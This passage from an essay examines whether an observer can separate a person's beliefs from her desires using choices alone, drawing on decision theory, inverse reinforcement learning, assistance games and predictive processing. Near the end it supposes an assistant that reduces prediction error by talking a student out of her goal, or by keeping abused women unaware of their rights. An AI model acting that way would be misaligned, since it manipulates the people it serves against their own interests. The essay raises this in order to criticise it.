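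It is hard to say whether any real person has values that are unlimited in both directions. She would have to rank no event as best and none as worst, but Broome notes that this isn't enough, and finds the known exact condition hard to interpret. Having values that are unlimited in only one direction doesn't make her probabilities unique, because replacing V with V/(1 + V), one of the permitted changes, turns values that run from 0 upwards without end into values between 0 and 1. Any finite set of choices is compatible with limited values, so an observer could never establish from someone's choices that her probabilities were unique.

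Another way to restore uniqueness in the traveller's case is to require that her choice of path be no evidence about which world she is in. Among the numbers that Bolker's theorem allows, only the realist's satisfy this. The requirement seems sensible for paths, but it doesn't hold for every choice. Broome discusses a woman playing a game against a twin who thinks very much as she does. Her acting nicely is good evidence that her twin will too, even though neither influences the other. So a person has beliefs about whether her actions are evidence about the world, and an observer who assumes what those beliefs are is assuming part of what he was supposed to infer from her preferences.

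Even recent work in this framework relies on more than preferences. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) models people who are unsure of their own values. In its example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Jeffrey's theory suits this case because it lets people divide a vague option, "we share the orange", into more precise ones. But when London and Mohseni calculate the value of such reflection, they score each option by its probability times its utility, which is Q.

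Two options with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and utilities of 1 and 2 have Qs of 0.8 and 0.4. If we subtract 1 from both utilities, the preferences are the same but the Qs become 0 and 0.2, so the second option now scores higher. Which option scores higher therefore depends on where we put the zero of utility, which the preferences don't determine.

### Betting on an operation

Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory is the best-known one that yields unique probabilities. It distinguishes states of the world, such as rain, from outcomes, such as winning $100. In his theory, people rank every way of attaching outcomes to states. Broome points out that some of these are causally impossible, such as a coin toss that decides tomorrow's weather. But this richer set of preferences let Savage infer probabilities from bets. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it doesn't presumably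 thinks rain is more likely than not.

This inference assumes that $100 is worth the same to her in both kinds of weather. Economists call this state-independent utility. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's axioms, his conditions on preferences, don't imply it. Without this assumption, infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the same choices.

Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage, with the example of a Mr Smith whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) works through four versions. Suppose Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants his honest opinion of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets. He thinks the chances are even, but he would enjoy money only half as much if she died. A bet that pays $100 if she lives is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and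 one that pays $100 if she dies is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. The theorist assumes state-independent utility, meaning that Mr Smith values money equally whether she lives or dies, and so concludes that he gives her a two in three chance of surviving. She might then agree to the operation because she thinks he is more confident than he is.

His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the mistake can't be detected from them. The same is true if his wife's death would make money worthless to him. The theorist then concludes that he is certain she will live.

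In the other two versions, his choices violate Savage's axioms, so the theorist can at least tell that something is wrong. In one, losing her would make him more cautious, and his utility for a sum of money might become its square root. With a $100 prize, the bet on her survival is then worth 50 to him and the bet on her death is worth 5. With a 25-cent prize, they are worth 0.125 and 0.25, so he seems to change his mind about her chances when the stakes change. In the other, her death would make him renounce worldly things and dislike receiving money, so he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death.

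In general, we can construct these undetected mistakes by multiplying the probability of each state by any positive number, dividing the utility of every outcome in that state by the same number, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. Multiplying Mr Smith's even chances by 1 for survival and 0.5 for death gives the theorist's two-thirds and one-third. This leaves more freedom than Bolker's theorem does, because each state can have a different multiplier. Baccelli concludes that the bets show only that Mr Smith gives some chance to any state in which the stakes matter to him.

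Savage replied that the example misdescribes the outcomes, which should be things like "$50 and my wife is alive". Baccelli objects that Mr Smith would then have to rank impossible acts, including one that gives him "$50 and my wife is alive" when the operation has failed. The reply would also rule out state-dependent utility by definition, though insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money depends on health.

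Other theorists accept that the probabilities aren't unique and look for a reason to prefer some of them. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, offer an economic reason for selecting one set. Baccelli prefers another of their proposals, asking about hypothetical lotteries. For example, a theorist could ask Mr Smith whether he prefers a 70 per cent chance of "she lives and I have $50" and a 30 per cent chance of "she dies and I have nothing" to some other combination. Because the question includes the probabilities, his own beliefs don't affect the answer. The theorist can use Mr Smith's answers to work out what money is worth to him in each state, and then infer his beliefs from his real bets.

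This would reveal the surgeon's even odds, but Mr Smith can't choose how likely his wife is to survive, so he can only say what he would prefer. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. That seems right, and if so, a machine that only watched Mr Smith bet could not discover what he believed, even if he never made an error.

### Prices that resemble probabilities

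Financial traders deliberately use odds like the ones the decision theorist inferred by mistake. Suppose next year will bring either a boom or a slump, with equal probability, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to people in a slump. They will pay twice as much for a contract that pays $1 in a slump as for one that pays $1 in a boom. Someone who buys both is sure to get $1, so if we ignore interest, the two prices add up to $1. The slump contract therefore costs about 67 cents and the boom contract about 33 cents.

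These prices behave like probabilities. Traders call them risk-neutral probabilities because a person who believed them and didn't mind risk would pay the same amounts. They are useful for pricing more complicated contracts. For example, a contract that pays $3 in a boom and nothing in a slump should cost about $1 (0.33 × $3), although its average payoff at the real odds is $1.50. If the market offers enough different contracts, the prices determine the risk-neutral probabilities uniquely.

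The prices don't determine the real odds, because a slump that is twice as likely as a boom would produce the same prices if a dollar were worth the same in both. An economist needs other evidence, such as how often slumps have happened, to tell the two explanations apart. Traders know this, so they don't treat risk-neutral probabilities as forecasts.

### A theorem that active inference relies on

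Some defenders of active inference appeal to the complete class theorem, a result from statistics. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. As *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* states the theorem, any admissible rule is the best one for at least one pair of prior beliefs and costs. The paper acknowledges that the pair may not be unique, but says active inference resolves this duality, "in one sense", by replacing the costs with prior beliefs about how one state leads to another. The agent believes it will move through the world in the way that keeps future costs low, and its actions make the belief true.

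A theorist can let prior beliefs account for the differences in behaviour, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer this to holding those beliefs fixed and letting the losses differ. In the family of models that *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes, which includes active inference, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−γ × loss), where γ sets how much losses matter.

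Suppose γ is 1 and two options have equal priors and losses of 0 and 1.1. Since e^(−1.1) is about one third, the agent picks the first option three times in four. It would choose the same way with priors of 0.75 and 0.25 and no losses. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes the prior as encoding "baseline beliefs or preferences", and we can't tell from the agent's choices which of the two it encodes.

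*What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* has a better argument for using priors. A function that gives each state a value can make an agent move towards better states, but it can't make an agent keep moving in a circle. Someone walking laps of a park would have to find every point on the path better than the one before, which is impossible because the path returns to its start. Prior beliefs about movement can describe laps, and the paper says that nearly all real movement, such as walking or writing, has circular parts. This is an advantage over values attached to single states but not over desires in general, because a person can want to walk a lap, and a utility function that ranks whole sequences of states can represent that desire.

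### Which probabilities does the person have?

Mr Smith could well have a definite opinion about the operation even though his bets don't reveal it. Many philosophers are realists about degrees of belief, which they take to be real features of a person's psychology that help cause her preferences. They therefore see no reason to expect her preferences alone to reveal her degrees of belief. The physicist E. T. Jaynes also put belief before preference, deriving the rules of probability from conditions on reasonable belief without mentioning preferences. On his approach, a person works out what the evidence supports before considering what she wants, so a rotation that changes her probabilities gets her beliefs wrong.

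The realist's simplest additional evidence is what people say. Elliott, in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, combines a person's preference ranking with a second ranking, of events by how confident she is in them. Under certain conditions, the two rankings together determine a unique probability function. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* also lists such judgements, along with unlimited values, as a way to make the probabilities in Jeffrey's theory unique. Asking the three travellers which of the four combinations is most likely could tell them apart. The realist among them would say that all four are equally likely, while the pessimist would choose "right path, Left World" and the optimist "left path, Left World".

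Some freedom remains even then, but it looks harmless. One transformation in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* replaces each probability *p* with 9*p* + 1, so that impossible events get 1 and certain ones get 10. The order of confidence stays the same, and a decision rule that subtracts the 1 leads to the same choices. This seems like measuring the same belief in different units, whereas the pessimist and the optimist would give different answers to a question about the world.

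If the travellers update by Bayes' rule, we can't tell them apart by watching them learn, because they will react alike to any news. The value of going left after learning some fact is the value of the combined event "I go left and the fact is true", and they already ranked all such events in the same order. For example, if a reliable stranger tells them that they are in Right World, the realist will prefer the right path by 0.5 to −0.5, and the pessimist will prefer it by 1.51 to 0.06.

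Learning helps only if we can compare the probabilities with something outside the traveller's head. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a probability of 0.75 happen about three-quarters of the time. The pessimist's numbers imply that three-quarters of trips down the left path take place in Right World. If a long record of trips shows that only half do, and we assume that the traveller has learned from the record, we can reject the pessimist's and optimist's numbers and keep the realist's.

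That assumption is often reasonable, but some people are pessimists, and an observer who can't rely on people to learn well or choose sensibly has even less basis for separating probability from utility. Optimistic predictive processing also denies the assumption for the stubborn predictions it identifies with desires. A defender could therefore say that the calibration test finds only the predictions that people revise. But the test would then separate beliefs from desires by how they respond to evidence, as Smith's causal reading does.

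## What would methods that infer goals from behaviour get wrong?

Most methods for inferring goals from behaviour take a person's choices and return a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. They typically assume that the person has learned from the results of past choices. If a method is wrong about what the person expects, the error ends up in the reward function, where an engineer will take it for a preference.

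### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour. A machine trained only to copy an expert's actions would be little help in situations the expert never faced, but one with a reward function can work out new actions.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare these methods with older ones from economics and find that the two fields use nearly the same mathematics. Both describe the person's world as a Markov decision process. This consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, a discount factor for later rewards, and a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance that an action in one state leads to each other state. A typical algorithm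 repeats four steps:

1. Guess a reward function.
2. Use the transition probabilities to work out how much reward each action would bring in the long run.
3. Predict that the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(long-run reward/σ), where σ sets how noisy the choices are.
4. Compare the prediction with the person's real choices, adjust the reward function and start again.

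For example, if real drivers spend less time on hills than simulated ones, the algorithm lowers the reward for hills. Rawat and Rust describe a model of this kind, with 360 million parameters, that Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

The person's beliefs matter at the second step. The calculation should use the transition probabilities she believes in, but the observer usually has only the real ones. Economists call the assumption that the two are the same "rational expectations". Some newer methods do without the table and learn directly from records of what followed each action, but Rawat and Rust point out that they still implicitly assume rational expectations.

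Even if the person's beliefs are correct, her behaviour in a single environment doesn't determine her rewards, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed. Suppose a man applies for a job that he values at 10, his chance of getting it is 30 per cent, and applying costs him 1. Applying is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to him. Another man doesn't care about the job but enjoys filling in the form, and values that at 2. Both apply. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general rule for constructing such alternatives:

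new reward = old reward + β × (expected value of *h* in the next state) − (value of *h* in the present state)

β is the discount factor, and *h* can be any function that gives a number to each state. In the example, β is 1 and *h* is 10 for having the job and 0 otherwise, which moves the reward for the job forward to the moment of applying. However much data an observer collects in this environment, both reward functions will fit it.

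Changing the environment can help. If the chance of getting the job falls to 5 per cent, the first man stops applying and the second continues. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its rewards up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a way of choosing which environments to observe, so that the expert gives as few demonstrations as possible. But this only works if the men know the chance has changed. If the first man doesn't, he will keep applying too, and the observer will wrongly conclude that he enjoys filling in forms.

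### Assistance games

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person behaves as though nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead treats the person and the robot as partners in a game, which researchers also call an assistance game. Only the person knows the parameters that describe what she wants. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of parameters. Each player sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's actual parameters.

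The robot therefore does better if it learns what she wants. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that she also has a reason to make her goals clear through her behaviour, because the robot will then be more helpful. She might take an exaggerated detour around the carpet to show that she wants it to stay clean.

In the standard version, both players use the game's single table of transition probabilities, so the person has correct beliefs about what her actions will do. The robot is uncertain about her reward but not about her beliefs.

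These methods may also misjudge whether a person is trying to teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) distinguishes people who act in order to teach from people who just do what works best for them. It proves that a robot does worse when it wrongly assumes a person is teaching than when it wrongly assumes she isn't. A robot that makes the first mistake might treat an unsent job application as a deliberate message that the person doesn't want the job.

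### Three people who don't apply for a job

Suppose applying for a job takes 1 unit of time and trouble, and the true chance of getting it is 30 per cent. Three women see the advertisement, and none applies.

- Ann values the job at 10 but thinks her chance is 5 per cent. Applying is worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 to her.
- Beth values the job at 1 and thinks her chance is 60 per cent. Applying is worth 0.6 × 1 − 1 = −0.4 to her.
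- Cath would be as pleased with the job as Ann, but her brain holds a very precise prediction that employers will reject her. She acts it out by not applying.

A friend then shows them good evidence that the chance is 30 per cent. Applying is now worth 2 to Ann, so she applies. It is worth −0.7 to Beth, who had overestimated her chance and still doesn't apply. Cath's prediction hardly changes, and she doesn't apply either.

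An observer who saw only the three unsent applications, and took each woman to be rational, could infer that her chance multiplied by her value was no more than 1. What this implies about her value depends on how the observer's method treats her beliefs:

| Treatment of beliefs | Ann (true value 10) | Beth (true value 1) | Cath (true value 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes them to be correct | At most 3.3 | At most 3.3 | At most 3.3 |
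| Knows them from asking | At most 20 | At most 1.7 | At most 100, if she says 1 per cent |
| Estimates them with the reward | Any value, with a low enough chance | Any value, with a low enough chance | Any value, with a low enough chance |

Standard inverse reinforcement learning and standard assistance games assume that a person's beliefs are correct. They give an acceptable answer for Beth, even though she is wrong about her chances, but the wrong answer for Ann and Cath. Asking people gives limits that include the true values, but the limits for Ann and Cath are too wide to be much use.

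Allowing for noise doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the observer initially thinks Ann is equally likely to value the job at 10 or at 1, assumes that she knows the true chance, and sets σ to 1. Someone who valued the job at 10 would fail to apply with a probability of 0.12, and someone who valued it at 1 with a probability of 0.67. After one unsent application, the observer thinks there is a 15 per cent probability that Ann values the job at 10. After three, for similar jobs, the probability is 0.6 per cent. The formula treats the mistakes as independent, which makes three in a row unlikely, but Ann makes the same mistake every time for the same reason.

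A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together would avoid this error but learn very little. If it considered only two possibilities, Ann's combination of belief and value and Beth's, ten unsent applications would raise the probability of Ann's from 50 to 60 per cent. More of the same behaviour is nearly useless here, and the observer needs to change something:

| What the observer does | Ann | Beth | Cath |
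|---|---|---|---|
| Shows her that the chance is 30 per cent | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Offers her the job for certain, at a price of 5 | Accepts | Refuses | May accept |
| Gets her an interview before she hears the news, which costs 0.2 to attend | Attends and does her best | Attends and does her best | Stays away or undersells herself |

Ann and Beth go to the interview because, even at their original estimates, it is worth 0.3 to Ann and 0.4 to Beth. The interview is the most informative test for Cath because it distinguishes expecting rejection from helping to bring it about.

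Resisting the news isn't enough to identify someone like her. A woman who has received 10 offers from 200 applications also has good reason to think her chance is 5 per cent. If she gives the new evidence the weight of 20 applications, her estimate rises only to 7.3 per cent, and she needs more than 10 per cent before it makes sense to apply for a job worth 10. But evidence with the weight of more than 50 applications would persuade her to apply, and she would do her best at an interview.

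Fear of rejection could also produce behaviour like Cath's. If a woman values the job at 10 and being turned down at −5, applying with a 30 per cent chance of getting it is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 − 1 = −1.5 to her. She might skip the interview as well. Unlike Cath, she would accept the evidence and say that her chance was 30 per cent, and she would apply if she could arrange never to hear about a rejection. An ordinary theory of beliefs and desires can explain her behaviour.

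### Any reward fits any behaviour

These tests assume something about how people respond to news and offers. Without such assumptions, even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour would not reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by modelling a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and it includes any biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. They suppose that an observer already knows the person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, and looks for combinations of planner and reward that produce it.

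Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the policy anyway. Whether Cath wants the job or wants to join a circus, some planner would turn that desire into exactly what she does.

Most of these combinations are absurd, so it is natural to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the planner and the reward. But three very simple combinations are absurd too:

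- The planner ignores rewards, and the reward is zero for everything. The person wants nothing and just behaves as she does.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does.
- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. She always does what she least wants.

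Each of these needs only a few lines added to a program for the policy. No combination of planner and reward can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the policy. A sensible account of the person needs more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as an informal conjecture, and the whole argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. But their conclusion holds without the conjecture. An observer can take the sensible account and reverse the signs, so that the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. The behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer, so the observer can't use simplicity to determine whether Ann wants a job or wants to avoid one. Counting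 the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions" about what someone is likely to want, or about what counts as reasonable thinking, which can't come from observation alone. Two such assumptions would let an observer tell Ann from Beth. The first is that people's beliefs respond to good evidence, and the second is that learning about their chances doesn't change how much they value a job. Ann's application after the news then shows that she had underestimated her chance. But the first assumption is false of Cath, and an observer who relied on it would conclude that she didn't much want the job. So an observer needs normative assumptions that are true of the particular person, and her behaviour alone can't show which ones are.

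Examining how a person reaches a decision might help to identify their goal. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker, and Bob can beat it only if he holds four tens. He has been betting confidently, and Alice decides to match his bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has them. Her algorithm would calculate from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second. Reading it could therefore show which goal she has, provided the observer knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob. Working that out for a human brain is a hard problem in itself.

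### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

Rawat and Rust show how far the data fall short. If a person has two possible actions in each of ten states, her behaviour provides ten numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. They count 211 unknowns in the discount factor, rewards and beliefs that might explain those ten numbers.

Researchers have to supply the missing information, for example by assuming the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server wants to win the game. This let them infer servers' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues attribute the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs. The method suits sport because everyone knows what counts as winning, but nobody can assume in the same way how much Ann values a job.

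Cognitive scientists estimate a person's goals and beliefs together. Rawat and Rust mention one framework, Bayesian Theory of Mind, in which an observer models a person as planning sensibly from beliefs that may be false. Looking for information is especially revealing. If a woman walks past the fridge to check a cupboard, finds it empty and comes back to the fridge for milk, she probably wanted something else and thought it might be in the cupboard. If Ann rang the employer to ask how many people had applied, she would show that she was interested in the job and unsure of her chances. But these inferences still depend on the person planning sensibly and accepting what she finds.

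Inferred rewards can fit behaviour well and still be wrong. Rawat and Rust note that an observer can always fit behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. If Ann applies for one job in ten, applying gets a reward of ln 0.1 = −2.3 and not applying gets ln 0.9 = −0.1. These rewards reproduce her past choices exactly, but they don't include her chance of getting a job, so they can't predict what she will do when she hears that it is 30 per cent.

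A system can plan for all the reward functions that fit the data instead of picking one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call these rewards the feasible set and recommend the action whose worst possible loss over that set is smallest. Suppose an assistant could apply for the job on Ann's behalf, which would lose her 1 whether or not she got it. The assistant knows only that she values the job between 0 and 10, and her true chance of getting it is 30 per cent. Applying loses at most 1, if she doesn't want the job at all. Not applying loses as much as 2, if she values it at 10, because she misses an expected gain of 3 minus the 1 lost by applying. The assistant should apply, or look for more information if a possible loss of 1 is too much.

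The guarantee holds only if the feasible set contains the true reward. An assistant that took Ann's beliefs to be correct would have concluded that she valued the job at no more than 3.3. It would then have calculated that not applying could lose nothing. Planning for the worst case protects Ann from the assistant's uncertainty about her reward, but not from its mistake about her beliefs. (For some purposes the mistake is harmless. An assistant that only has to predict whether Ann will ignore the next advertisement doesn't need to know why she ignored the last one.)

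An agent's behaviour may not reveal the beliefs that will matter in a new situation, even to an observer who knows exactly what the agent wants. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI system that has learned the effects of two treatments correctly, and whose utility anyone can measure. They ask which treatment it would choose for patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by another drug. Two models of how blood pressure and the disease are connected fit everything the system has done, but they imply different choices. An observer can conclude only that the system regards the second treatment as somewhere between 0.4 worse and 0.8 better than the first, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1.

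The same is true of people. Someone who knew what Ann wanted and how she had behaved in the ordinary job market might still not know whether she thought qualifications or personal contacts got people hired. Her response to an offer of free training would depend on which she believed.

### People who are still learning

Ann's mistake might not last. If she occasionally applied for jobs and kept track of the results, she would find out that she was better placed than she thought. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is improving in this way. One of its examples is a film recommendation system whose user is still finding out which films she likes.

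They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner makes mistakes, but her average loss compared with always choosing the best action shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × estimated reward), where β now measures how consistently she picks what seems best, and her estimates converge on the true rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then ask whether the observer's total error can grow more slowly than the number of choices, so that the average error disappears:

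| What the observer tries to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| An action that is about as good as the best | Possible | Open |
| The probabilities with which a Boltzmann chooser would pick each action | Impossible | Open |
| The value of every action | Impossible | Possible |

The observer can find good actions by copying the no-regret learner's last one, since her mistakes become rarer over time. But he can't recover how much she values each action. If she always takes the same action, she might like only that one or like them all equally, and her behaviour would never show which.

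The Boltzmann learner's mistakes are informative because she makes serious ones less often than mild ones. If β is 1 and she picks one film 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, their values to her differ by ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. The observer can apply this formula to her choices so far, and her early confusion affects the estimate less as the record grows.

The open questions in the table concern specific bounds that Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture. Their result about values implies a weaker guarantee about the best action, at least for repeated choices in a single situation. If every estimated value is within 0.1 of the true value, the action with the highest estimate is at most 0.2 worse than the best action.

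Cath loses 2 each time she passes up a job that she values at 10 and has a 30 per cent chance of getting. Her average loss stays at 2 however many such jobs she passes up, so she isn't a no-regret learner. Her estimate doesn't converge on the truth, so she isn't a Boltzmann learner in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' sense either. The positive results in the table therefore don't apply to her, no matter how long the observer watches.

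### Is this a problem about predictive minds?

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit used a case like Cath's to argue that predictive processing creates a problem for value learning. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit says that if the theory is right, it is "hardly possible to disentangle" beliefs from motivations, because a motivation affects the world only through layers of a generative model that are full of beliefs. In Kulveit's example, someone whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring them about, because this reduces prediction error.

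Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, agreed that inferring someone's values is difficult but doubted that predictive processing revealed any new difficulty. He argued that the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, which changes probabilities and utilities together without changing preferences, already causes a serious problem in standard decision theory. Kulveit replied that the rotation is a different and more limited problem, because it allows fewer transformations and preserves the structure of decisions.

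Demski is right about the general difficulty. Ann and Beth are ordinary expected utility maximisers, yet an observer who sees only that neither sent her application can't tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also doesn't assume that brains are predictive. Kulveit's conclusion is too strong, because a belief and a motivation can use the same machinery and still respond differently to news or to a guaranteed offer.

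But Kulveit is right that the rotation doesn't cover the person who expects failure. Rotated beliefs and desires respond to news exactly as the originals do, whereas Cath and Ann respond differently. Predictive processing adds the hypothesis that people make mistakes to keep a firmly held prediction true, by distorting their beliefs and choosing worse actions. These mistakes are systematic because they always go in the same direction. They are also motivated, in the sense that Cath's brain acts to protect the prediction instead of merely failing to correct it.

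This matters for inference because random errors cancel out over a long record, but Cath's behaviour creates evidence for her prediction. Suppose she goes to 20 interviews, undersells herself at every one and gets no offers. An economist would estimate her chance from this record as zero, so her prediction would pass the test of calibration. If her chance really were zero, it would be sensible not to apply whatever the job was worth, so the economist could learn nothing from her decision not to apply about how much she wanted it. The 30 per cent is the chance for someone who tries, and her record includes no interview in which she did.

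The hypothesis still needs evidence. Kulveit suggested that people will be biased towards actions that prove their models right, even when those actions harm them. Demski agreed but offered a social explanation, that people benefit from looking right in front of others. To separate the two explanations, Demski proposed an experiment on animals that don't live in groups. For example, an animal might push an object towards a target while receiving false feedback about where it is. When the feedback becomes accurate, an animal that acts to confirm its predictions should first go back to where it thought it was. Demski pointed out that an animal might also go back because it knew the rest of the route from there.

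Optimistic predictive processing gives the strongest reason to expect people like Cath, but it has less experimental support than the versions that store preferences separately. Designers of value learning systems can allow for her without accepting either theory. They could add a parameter to their model of the person for how far her expectations move in response to good evidence, and estimate it from how she reacts to news. To distinguish Cath from a cautious woman with a long record of rejections, they would also need to see what each does at an interview.

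## If a goal is a prediction, what counts as helping someone?

An assistant that correctly worked out why Cath avoids interviews would still have to decide what to do for her. It could help her prepare for one, or help her go on expecting rejection and being right. The second option would keep her prediction error low, though it sounds perverse.

An assistant can reduce a person's prediction error by changing the world or by changing the prediction. Suppose a student firmly predicts a mark of 80 but is heading for 60. The assistant could tutor her until she is heading for 75, which leaves an error of 5. Or it could persuade her that 62 would be a good mark for someone like her, which leaves an error of 2 and takes less work. An assistant instructed to reduce her prediction error should therefore talk her out of her goal.

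The belief and desire picture explains what is wrong with this. Her desire for 80 is satisfied only if she gets 80, so talking her out of it removes the desire without satisfying it. The assistant may still correct her beliefs, for example about what the exam covers, because accurate beliefs help her get what she wants.

Separating beliefs from desires rules out the persuasion only if we add a rule that success is measured by her present desires. An assistant that tried to satisfy whatever desires she ended up with would also talk her down to 62. The separation lets us state the rule, but it doesn't give us a reason to adopt it.

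Under preference predictive processing, preferred outcomes are stored separately, so an assistant could follow the same rule by treating them as fixed. Under optimistic predictive processing, the assistant could go only by how firm a prediction is, because high precision turns a prediction into a goal, and a goal that loses precision stops being one. The assistant could fulfil the firm predictions and revise the others, but then it would have to fulfil Cath's very firm prediction of rejection.

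### Values as low prediction error

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI safety, has proposed grounding human values in minimising prediction error. Worley describes the brain as a hierarchy of control systems, each of which produces a positive signal when its error is small and a negative one when its error is large. In this account, "good" and "bad" are names for how those signals feel. Worley prefers this approach to inferring values from behaviour because researchers might one day measure the signals directly, and because it would also work for people who choose irrationally.

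Readers raised the dark room problem, objecting that solitary confinement is bad even though it is predictable, and that children are often delightful despite being unpredictable. Worley answered, as other defenders have, that some predictions resist revision. Worley added that a separate control system might expect some surprise and produce a negative signal when life gets too dull.

The critics replied that a value the system can't revise is only a set point, not a prediction in the ordinary sense. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C isn't forecasting that the room will be that warm. People presumably evolved an appetite for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, not because it accurately predicted how much sugar they would find. Worley largely accepted this and was happy to speak of set points instead.

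The concession weakens the proposal as a guide to helping people. "Bring people to their set points" just means helping them reach their goals, whereas "minimise prediction error" sounds like a discovery about what is good for everyone. The revised proposal leaves open which goals count and whether an assistant may change them. Measuring the brain wouldn't settle these questions, since the student's error signal would fall if she got her 80, if she stopped caring, or if a drug suppressed the signal. Worley answered the worry about drugs by saying that people's objections to drugged contentment must also be somewhere in the brain, so a full account would include them. That is probably true, but we would still need a way to weigh the signals when they conflict.

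### Someone who expects to fail

Cath predicts that she will be rejected for the job, but she would be pleased to get it. A defender of optimistic predictive processing therefore has to find another prediction that the job would fulfil, perhaps that people will value her. The defender can say that this prediction doesn't lead her to act because she sees no way to make it true. On this view, an assistant should fulfil the prediction that people will value her and correct the prediction of rejection, even though the second controls her behaviour.

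An assistant should help fulfil the predictions whose failure would disappoint someone and correct the ones whose failure would be welcome, since how firmly the person holds a prediction can't show which to do. Cath would be relieved to get an unexpected job offer, while a mark of 60 would disappoint the student. This rule works for most fears and hopes, but only because it sorts predictions by whether the person wants them to come true.

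### Hopes that have shrunk

The test of disappointment fails for someone who has stopped hoping. A woman who has always been poor may expect little and get exactly that. Her prediction error is then close to zero, so an assistant that tried to reduce it would have almost nothing to do.

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances. The standard example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice if people adjust their wants to what they can get. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him. The economist Amartya Sen, quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* by Ingrid Robeyns, made a similar point about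 poverty. A hungry, homeless and sick person can still score well on desire satisfaction if they have "learned to have 'realistic' desires and to take pleasure in small mercies".

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She later left, came to hold firm views about her bodily integrity, and helped other women report violence to the police.

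Vasanti's case is awkward for the idea that desires are predictions, because her expectations had adapted to the abuse but she still thought it was bad. A defender of the idea can say that her body still predicted freedom from pain. But learning that she had a right to better treatment would have increased her prediction error, at least until she got away. For a woman who could not leave, the increase might be permanent. An assistant that minimised prediction error would therefore have a reason not to tell such women about their rights.

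Lowering one's hopes can also be wise. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, separates several processes that critics of adaptive preferences tend to run together:

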